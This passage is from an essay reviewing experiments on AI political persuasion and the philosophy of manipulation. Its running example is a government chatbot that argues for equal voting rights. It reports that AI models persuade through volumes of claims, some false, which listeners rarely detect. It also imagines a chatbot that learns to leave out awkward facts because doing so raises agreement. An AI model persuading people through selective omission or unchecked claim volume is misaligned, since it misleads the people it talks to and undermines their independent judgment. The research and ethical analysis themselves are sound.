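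Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten British policy proposals, talked by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The models had instructions to argue with facts and evidence. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second exchange.

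A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, nonpolitical topic. This comparison is useful because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and some may become more agreeable after any pleasant chat. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people they talked to and those of the control group, adjusted for everyone's initial ratings. One percentage point (pp) is one point on the 100-point scale.

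On this measure, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 pp. The researchers compared them with five groups of people:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Three hours of practice in a tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
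| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its average across all three.)

The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance against the AI. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, and the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, no individual's estimated effect was as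 large as the AI's. The largest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments.

The setting did favour the AI in one respect, because the human persuaders had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. A good canvasser may rely on being friendly in person, and people might also do better with friends or patients who already trust them. But a government department would also be writing to strangers on a screen, so the experiments match its situation fairly well.

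### Speed and length

To try to close the gap, the researchers first built a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Debaters who used it wrote messages 19% longer than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

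The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds a message, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

People did not lose patience with the slower AI, and they talked to it for about as many turns. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. The researchers think the AI's advantage comes mainly from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, accurate or not. Because they changed length and speed together, it is unclear from this test which matters more.

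The AI could immediately give people several times as much to read as the debaters could, so it didn't need any insight into people that the debaters lacked. A department that wanted a less persuasive chatbot could therefore make it write less and more slowly, though it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

### What is left after ten months

Earlier studies followed people for a month or two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai put the share at roughly a third for an experiment on American voters. Belief in conspiracy theories may return more slowly. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice, cites an experiment in which tailored AI dialogues reduced such belief by about 20%, and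 the effect lasted two months.

The comparison with expert humans has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI had at first moved these people by 12.9 pp, but by the follow-up only 1.9 pp of that was left, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 pp more persuasive than the humans and had kept 14% of its initial effect, compared with their 5%.

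The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the people who took part may differ from those who did not. However, participants were about equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so dropout probably does not explain the AI's remaining lead.

Some of the effect remained after ten months, which makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for so long. The follow-up is also weak evidence that the AI didn't persuade people by overwhelming them. Its long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions adopted without much thought tend to be short-lived. If the AI had worked this way, its effect might have faded faster than the human effect, but it didn't. The evidence is weak because so little of the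 human effect was left for comparison.

The fading is only partly reassuring for the man with the weekly chatbot. Most of the effect of a single conversation would be gone within a year, perhaps because his friends, newspaper and old habits had returned him to his earlier views. But the department contacts him again after seven days, when much of the effect is probably still there. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

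### What the department's file adds

The department's chatbot uses records about the man and also responds to what he types. People who worry about "microtargeting" are usually thinking of the records, and most experiments on personalization test only those. But an AI without records still responds to what the person types, so these experiments measure how much records add to a conversation that already adapts to the person.

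In the largest of them, it added very little. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations:

- They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, such as age and party.
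- They trained a second model to use all of this information when choosing between possible replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the AI's persuasive effect, and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The effects of two same-size versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.50 points apart.

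In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who faced GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who faced a human without it. Without the information, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

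That 81% combines the effect of the information with the effect of using an AI. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalization raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. That interval is compatible with a large benefit and with none, which is not very surprising with about 150 debates in each group.

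Personal details might still have mattered more in these debates than in the larger experiments. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present much evidence and had more to gain from choosing the right point. This is speculation, but it would be worth testing, because if a department shortened its chatbot's replies to make them less persuasive, the personal details in its records might become more useful for persuasion.

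Most other studies have found that personalization has little effect. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for one of two candidates in Poland's presidential election. Afterward, the candidate preferences of people who had heard opposite sides differed by 9.9 points. This gap was 1.6 points smaller without personalization, which was not a significant change, and 7.7 points smaller when the models had to avoid facts and evidence. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

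Tailoring can also make an AI assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city whose experts wanted to set aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments for everyone, but for some people it explained them through their work, studies or hobbies. This tailoring made a neutral-sounding assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Without tailoring, a chatty assistant that praised people's questions was also less persuasive than the neutral one. With tailoring, it did about as well as the neutral assistant without tailoring.

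Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds may have diluted the arguments or made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The differences did not appear in people's decisions. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

There is some evidence on the other side. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite four studies with 1,788 people in which personalized messages from ChatGPT had more influence than untailored ones. In their own experiment, GPT-4 wrote political texts tailored to each reader's profile, which moved opinions no more than a neutral text did. They tailored every AI-written text, so their result shows only that tailoring isn't enough by itself, not what it adds.

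A better argument for taking personalization seriously is that researchers have tailored messages to the wrong facts about people. Yazan and colleagues attribute this argument to Teeny and Matz, who point out that tailoring a message to someone's age or party should not help if that person cares little about either. Personality or moral outlook might work better, and a department with years of records might be able to infer both. But in the 2025 experiments, personalization added less than 1 percentage point even though the AI had people's own written reasons for their opinions, which should be among the most relevant information available.

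### Responding to what someone types

It is harder to say how much the chatbot gains from responding to the man's own words. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). Some of this difference may be due to length, since the conversations averaged nine minutes and could contain far more argument than 200 words. Argyle and colleagues did not find that interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

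Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method close to the way the department's chatbot looks for the argument most likely to work. They trained a model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would persuade the person. At each turn, the AI drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for commercial models from leading developers.

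The handicapped AI could still fit every reply to what the person had just written, but it did no better than the coached debaters, who could do the same. Measuring the value of responding directly would require comparing a normal conversation with one of the same length in which the AI ignored everything the person wrote, and these researchers did not try that.

A weekly chatbot would also remember earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. The AI remembered the previous days for some participants, had a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand for others, and had neither for a control group. Talking to the AI repeatedly changed how competent, useful and close it seemed to people more than personalization did. Personalization affected how people shared information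 and sought advice, but the researchers did not try to change anyone's politics.

So a rule that kept the department's records from the chatbot would protect the man's privacy but would probably leave the chatbot with most of its persuasive power.

### Votes, petitions and money

Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote, which is closer to behaviour than an opinion rating on a 100-point scale, but did not observe how they actually voted. In the 2024 American presidential election, people who talked to an AI that supported Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to one that supported Donald Trump. In Canada in 2025, the equivalent difference for Mark Carney was 8.4 points. Both figures compare AIs that supported opposing candidates, so the effect of either AI alone would be smaller. The effect was presumably weaker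 in the United States because nearly everyone had already made up their mind about Trump.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that observed what people did. The experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only completed signatures. Compared with a neutral AI chat, persuasive AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

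The fourth experiment in the comparison with expert humans tested charitable giving. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. Neither effect was detectable when the participants got another £1 about four and a half months later.

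AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions, but how much it changes opinions doesn't seem to predict how much it changes behaviour. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were no better than the rest at getting people to sign it (correlation 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. With only 15 combinations and eight strategies to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but they would probably have detected a strong one.

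The probable reason is that AI changed the opinions of one group and the actions of another. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This limits what we can infer from the petition results about the man in the example, who is a dissenter. The department might get him to view equal voting rights more favourably without persuading him to act. It could more easily mobilise citizens who already agreed with it, but that is closer to campaigning than to the persuasion of dissenters that Brettschneider had in mind.

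### From paid volunteers to reluctant citizens

All these experiments differ from the department's plan in ways that could make the chatbot weaker or stronger. The participants had chosen to take part, usually for money. In the comparison with human experts, they earned about £12 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. The man in the example has not volunteered for anything and might close the window after one message. Vargiu and Nai similarly note that in real politics people are surrounded by competing messages and can avoid the ones they dislike. On the other hand, participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average.

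The AI also did not speak for the participants' own government. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, supported the comparison with expert humans, but the AI did not argue on its behalf. Official backing might make a chatbot more credible to some citizens and much less credible to others. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they had reason to think it was biased. A dissenter has an obvious reason to think a government chatbot is biased. He may also tell it he agrees because he is afraid of the government, which would then have trouble telling whether the chatbot had persuaded him.

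Warning people about AI persuasion may not protect them much. The AI persuaded some participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments even though they knew it would try to, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Most participants had a single short conversation about any given issue, and most of the issues were ordinary matters of policy. Opinions about who to vote for may be more deeply held. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for personalized GPT-4 on topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, although their estimate for these topics was very imprecise. Lin and colleagues, however, found that AI raised support for legalising psychedelic drugs by about 15 points among strong opponents in Massachusetts before a vote on the issue. That result comes from only 99 people, and psychedelics were probably not central to many of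 their identities.

### How far "irresistible" fits

In the comparison with expert humans, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. That is a large effect for 15 minutes of typing, although just over half of the opponents still did not support the policy. Some of those who changed sides had probably started just short of the midpoint, where a small shift is enough, and a few might have crossed it even after a neutral chat.

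Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalization would move people by 15.9 pp on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 pp. A man who began at 20 on the scale and moved 26.5 points would finish at 46.5, still slightly opposed. The researchers also estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 pp. A department would presumably use newer models than any in these experiments, so the figures may be too low, but they give no reason to expect that the next generation will convince everybody.

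Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, judged AI to be "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". The later comparison with world champions makes "not extraordinarily" a little harder to defend, since none of the humans matched the AI. But an AI can persuade better than all of them and still be far from irresistible. Hardly anyone thinks a champion debater who moves her listeners 8 pp takes away their freedom to disagree. A critic who thinks an AI does so by moving them 13 pp needs a reason for drawing the line between 8 and 13.

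The critic could reply that an average can hide people who were moved much more than others. An average of 13 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. Researchers cannot easily tell these apart, because they never see what the same person would have thought without the conversation. If a minority of people are very persuadable, the man may be one of them, and the chatbot may be close to irresistible for him. The experiments do not rule this out, but they provide little evidence for it.

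A typical citizen can therefore resist a single conversation. He may well keep his opinion, and if he changes it, he will probably drift back towards his old view. The effect is more troubling when the department talks to many people. If it talked to a million opponents of a policy and was as persuasive as the AI in these experiments, it could expect about 480,000 of them to support the policy by the end of the conversation, even though any one of them might not have changed their mind.

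## Whether selected and tailored reasons amount to manipulation

A persuader can wrong people without threatening them or being hard to resist. A clumsy swindler, for example, wrongs the few people he fools, even though most people see through him. So even if the department coerces nobody and most citizens can keep their opinions, the man in the example may object to how the chatbot changed his mind, and he would probably call it manipulation.

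### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons to change her plans. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Most philosophers have answered that manipulation bypasses reason, is a kind of trickery, or is a kind of pressure.

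The clearest cases of bypassing reason are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine them. None of Irving's tactics cuts out Tonya's thinking completely, so on a strict version of this account none of them would count as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version, on which manipulation is influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers misdirection well, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. The man reads everything the chatbot writes, so it does not bypass his reason in the strict sense. But he can't see which arguments the software rejected, or what in his file made it choose this one.

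On the trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves consider the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A salesman who plays on a customer's fear is manipulating the customer if he thinks the fear is silly, but not if he shares it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails, but the account suggests that officials could usefully ask whether they themselves would think it reasonable to be convinced by a given argument.

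If an AI system picks whatever argument is likely to work, the department may have no opinion about that argument. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, compares AI persuaders to sophists, who will argue any side for a fee, and to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. Having no opinion hardly excuses the department, which chose to have software look for what works.

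The pressure account fits nagging and emotional blackmail, where the victim knows what is happening and may give in to make it stop. On this account, whether the chatbot manipulates someone depends less on what its messages contain than on how often it sends them.

### When giving reasons counts as rational persuasion

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. The definition that McKenna borrows comes from Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*. In full, it has four conditions:

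1. The speaker brings it about that the listener adopts an attitude.
2. The speaker does so only by giving the listener reasons for it.
3. The listener adopts it because he recognises some of those reasons.
4. The speaker intends all of this.

Mitchell and Douglas claim only that these conditions are sufficient, so an attempt that fails one of them might still be rational persuasion. They define a reason as a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, which excludes false statements. The speaker must also state the reason openly. A film with split-second images of damaged lungs presents a good reason to stop smoking, but does not give it in their sense. The third condition rules out changing someone's mind by accident. For example, someone phones a friend to say that the friend's old mobile is insecure. The friend doesn't care about security, but notices during the call how bad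 the sound is and decides to replace the phone, so the caller has changed the friend's mind without persuading her.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to AI systems, which may not have intentions. McKenna avoids this problem by treating whoever deploys the system as the persuader, which here is the department. He concedes that difficulties may arise when the persuader doesn't know which reasons the system gave, and a department with a million conversations to read usually wouldn't know.

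In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, avoid the question of intentions by classifying the system's outputs. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

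El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice, which is a problem for laws such as the European Union's ban on some manipulative AI. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. An observer could sort most of the coach's remarks into one kind or the other, but a single remark that both gives a relevant fact and exploits a mental shortcut is harder to classify. AI persuasion may consist largely of such remarks.

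### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify every checkable factual claim a persuader made and check it against the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Coaching raised the elite debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five.

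The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or a different version of the AI. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI was not just wearing people down with long messages.

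This is strong evidence that claims matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims by itself.

The findings on accuracy are more worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). True and false claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

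The department therefore cannot rely on citizens to catch its chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot in the example tells the man nothing false, but a real department would have to work to achieve that accuracy. Some models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A department that judged models only by how many minds they changed would have little reason to prefer the accurate ones.

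### Whether true claims inform or overload

If all 37 claims are true and relevant, one could say that the man is now better informed about the religion he dislikes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, and Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls it "a good thing". People don't usually call an encyclopedia manipulative because it contains many facts.

The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) takes the opposite view. It compares AI persuasion to a style of speech that bombards the listener with facts and statistics until they become hard to pick apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a rapid stream of claims might leave people "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters most.

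If the number of claims the AI made impaired people's reasoning, it probably did so by making them take facts on trust, rather than by giving them more than they could follow. Conversations in the experiments had six or seven exchanges, and the AI made about six claims in each message. Most adults could read a message in a little over a minute, and a conversation timed out only after somebody had been inactive for four minutes. People therefore had time to read and follow the claims, but nobody could have checked all six before replying.

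Whether this is manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't determine from their data. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. In both cases he is responding to reasons. (The second possibility might also help explain why personal data added so little in other experiments, since a chatbot that can offer 37 arguments has less need to know in advance which one will convince him.) But he might instead take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims. The conversation could then count as manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim in it was true.

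An experiment could test this by keeping the number of true claims constant and replacing the strong ones with weak ones. If people were just as persuaded, most of the persuasive effect would come from the number of claims.

It can be reasonable to be impressed by a long list of reasons. When people had to find their own facts, a position with many true points in its favour was often better supported than one with few. The length of a list becomes an unreliable guide when one side can produce a list on demand for any conclusion it likes. The department has a machine that can do this, and the man may have no comparable machine or may not think to use one.

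### True reasons that mislead

Mitchell and Douglas argue that persuasion can meet all four of their conditions and still wrong the listener. They begin with five features that philosophers have blamed for making coercion, manipulation and similar influences wrong:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It induces the person to make a mistake.
- It treats the person as less than a moral or rational equal.
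- It leads to harm.
- The persuader lacks the standing to influence the person in that way.

Each of these features counts against an influence, though other considerations might outweigh it. Mitchell and Douglas then look for the same features in cases of rational persuasion.

The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a politician who visits a working-class neighbourhood in a recession and talks about jobs, without telling the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut public funding for AIDS research. He announces the cuts to a group worried about the deficit. Mills thinks this is acceptable, because no speech can cover everything and he may reasonably talk about what each audience cares about most.

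Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician is not choosing his topics by what each audience cares about. The lobbying group may care as much about medical research as about gay rights, but he leaves medical research out because mentioning it would lose him votes. His listeners may wrongly assume that he has nothing important to say about it. He is also arguably using them as tools for getting elected rather than treating them as equals.

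Standing is less of a problem for the department than for most persuaders. Mitchell and Douglas are concerned with persuaders such as an acquaintance who offers a pregnant woman unsolicited arguments about whether to have an abortion. Her pregnancy is not the acquaintance's business, but if Brettschneider is right, citizens' equal status is the state's business. Accepting that his neighbours should vote also does the man no obvious harm. The more serious questions are whether the chatbot misleads him and whether it treats him as someone who can think.

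### Two dissenters, two sets of facts

The chatbot might also talk to a woman in the same town who shares the man's opinion for a different reason. He believes that followers of the religion live off other people, while she believes that they vote as their clergy tell them to.

The chatbot convinces him by telling him that followers are as likely as anyone else to have a job and that they pay tax at the same rates. It doesn't mention that their families are larger and receive more child benefit. It convinces her by telling her that followers divided between the parties at the last national election much as their neighbours did. It leaves out a council election two years earlier, when nearly all the followers voted for the candidate the clergy endorsed.

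Everything the chatbot said was true, and both people changed their minds because of it, so this looks like rational persuasion. Giving them different arguments was not wrong in itself, because they had different objections and a good teacher would also have answered each pupil's own. If the chatbot did something wrong, it was in leaving out what it did.

The chatbot's selection of facts led the man to believe that followers cost the public no more than anyone else, which is false. The department might defend the omissions as irrelevant, since nobody else loses the vote for claiming child benefit or listening to a priest. But if child benefit is irrelevant to the right to vote, so are jobs and taxes, which the chatbot discussed. The department may correct the man's beliefs about who pays for whom, or it may tell him that the right to vote doesn't depend on who pays. It can't fairly tell him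 about jobs and taxes and then leave out child benefit as irrelevant.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion deliberately withholds true information because the listener might take it as evidence against that conclusion. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect this. In his example, Anna wants to convince Bob of her strong pro-choice position on abortion. She knows facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but keeps quiet about them because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate. Breakey thinks this is normally wrong, because Anna has decided without Bob's knowledge or consent that he cannot be trusted with the evidence.

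Breakey allows several excuses, but most don't apply to the chatbot. A persuader with little time may stick to her best points, but Breakey says this excuse runs out in long or repeated communications, and the chatbot writes every week. Someone writing for a general audience can't deal with every reader's private doubts, but the chatbot writes for one reader and picked its argument by predicting what would convince him. Because it has the information to address his concerns, avoiding them is harder to excuse.

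The department's best excuse is that people should expect advocates to be one-sided, just as they expect a salesman not to recommend a rival's product. But Breakey warns that manipulation remains possible when expectations are unclear, and a government service described as civic education sounds more like a teacher than a salesman. The department could fix this by announcing that the chatbot argues for one side and may leave out facts that favour the other. The man would then know to look elsewhere for those facts, although Breakey doesn't claim that persuasion is acceptable whenever it falls outside his definition of manipulation.

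The software may also have learned to leave out child benefit without any official choosing this, because people who heard about it in earlier conversations were harder to convince. Under Breakey's definition, which requires deliberate suppression, nobody would then have manipulated the man, but he would be no better off. Officials who know that their software learns to omit awkward facts, and keep using it, are in much the same position as Anna.

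A better chatbot would mention the awkward fact and answer it. It could tell the man that these families do receive more child benefit, but that pensioners also receive more from the state than other people and nobody proposes to take away their vote. This might convince fewer people. Those it did convince would already have heard the strongest objection from the department itself, so they would be less likely to abandon their new opinion when a neighbour brings up child benefit. Breakey similarly argues that Bob's belief is vulnerable if the missing evidence turns up, and that he will probably resent Anna when it does.

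However, the department can't disclose everything. If 37 facts on one side overwhelm someone, adding 37 on the other side will not help him. A more sensible rule would require the chatbot to mention the one or two facts that this listener would be most likely to consider decisive. It would make little sense to require this of a monument, but a system designed to predict his reactions should be able to do it.

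### Fox's third limit

Brettschneider's rules do not clearly forbid any of this. The man's opinion is a permitted target, and leaving out a fact about child benefit does not obviously violate anyone's fundamental rights. Fox objects that Brettschneider's tolerance of emotion and rhetoric would also let the state sweep citizens along from one point to the next, as long as it gave reasons somewhere along the way. He uses the term "extra-rational" for methods that go beyond clearly presenting reasons, and he has two main arguments against letting the state use them freely.

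The first concerns autonomy. Fox holds that people are autonomously committed to a value only if they endorse it for the reasons in its favour. This matters most for moral values, because they become part of how people understand themselves. His deliberately trivial example is a man in a pub who makes room for anyone carrying more than two pints because he thinks of himself as the kind of person who makes room, not because he is obeying a rule about pints. If the state uses stirring music or clever phrasing to give someone a value like this, it takes away their chance to work out for themselves who they want to be.

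Fox supports this with Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which says people should obey a legitimate authority because doing so helps them act on their own reasons better than deciding for themselves would. That may justify telling citizens what to do about climate change, but it doesn't justify shaping what they care about. The state is also doing more than giving expert advice, since a financial adviser whose client ignores him does not play the national anthem to change the client's mind.

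Fox's other main argument responds to Brettschneider's hope that democratic persuasion will make democracies more stable. Fox replies that most people have at some point been won over by an impressive talk, then found that they couldn't reproduce the argument and drifted back to their old opinion. He thinks values that people hold for reasons last longer, because betraying those values means betraying oneself.

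The experiments make the argument from stability look too simple, because even the AI's factual arguments had lost most of their effect after ten months. Fox could reply that reading facts for a quarter of an hour is not the same as reflecting on them, and that someone who has just read 37 of them is especially likely to forget how the argument went. That is plausible, but it would mean that avoiding rhetoric isn't enough to make persuasion last.

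Fox's solution is a third limit, which he calls autonomy-based. The state may use extra-rational methods only "in order to make citizens sensitive to considerations" that bear on their political decisions. He imagines a documentary for a state museum about Ireland's Magdalene Laundries, which effectively imprisoned tens of thousands of women and made them work. The director may use music to draw attention to testimony that viewers might otherwise pass over, but not simply to make them feel what she wants. The same music could therefore be acceptable or not, depending on her intention.

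A purely factual chatbot would seem to satisfy this limit automatically, because it uses no extra-rational methods. It would not lose much persuasive power either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Fox worried about a state that would be too stirring, but the AI, the most persuasive system in these experiments, was rather dry and used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

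The chatbot could still defeat the purpose of the limit. If the length of its list alone persuades people, that length is an extra-rational method, and it doesn't draw their attention to anything. Leaving out child benefit makes the man *less* sensitive to something he would consider relevant. Fox says emotional appeals go wrong when their purpose is to drive people towards a particular conclusion, which is what the department built its chatbot to do.

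This last objection may rule out too much, because democratic persuasion always aims at a conclusion. Fox accepts the goal of winning people over to equal citizenship, so he presumably means that the state should do this by helping them see reasons, and accept the result if they don't. A test of intention is hard to apply to software, though, because every official in the department might sincerely want to inform people while the software learned to do whatever raised agreement. It would be more useful to ask what the department trains and rewards the system to do. A chatbot rewarded when people could state the best argument on each side would fit Fox's limit much better than one rewarded when they gave in.

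### Whether being convinced is still evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, raises a problem that would remain even if the man's new opinion were true and the chatbot had not tricked him. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. If so, highly persuasive arguments from AI will undermine our justification for the beliefs we form through argument.

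The article calls the mechanism "undercutting defeat". An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Someone who sees a red wall has good reason to think it is red, until she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but she can no longer conclude that from how it looks.

Finding an argument convincing is evidence for its conclusion only if people are convinced of true conclusions more often than false ones. Suppose that human persuaders convince a listener of true conclusions 60% of the time and of false ones 20% of the time. If he first thinks a conclusion is 50% likely and they convince him, he should raise that to 75%, because being convinced is three times as common when the conclusion is true. Now suppose that an AI system can convince him 90% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false. Being convinced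 by it gives him no evidence, so he should still consider the conclusion 50% likely.

The experiments show that today's systems are nowhere near 90%. But the worry also applies to a weaker persuader if its success has little to do with the truth, and the finding that listeners barely notice false claims suggests that today's systems partly fit that description. The problem could also spread beyond chatbots. If AI writes many of the arguments people come across, they may have reason to doubt a convincing article even when they don't know who wrote it.

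McKenna gives the best reply. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lower taxes, and after thinking about them he becomes less confident that taxes should rise, he has updated his opinion on new evidence. It is hard to see what would be irrational about that. Readers often have to trust a source about facts they can't check, but human sources also lie, make mistakes and mislead, and McKenna sees no reason to trust AI less than people in general. A very well-informed friend would be a better guide than a chatbot, but few people have such a friend on every subject, and an ill-informed friend would be a worse one. It is also unrealistic to think everything through alone.

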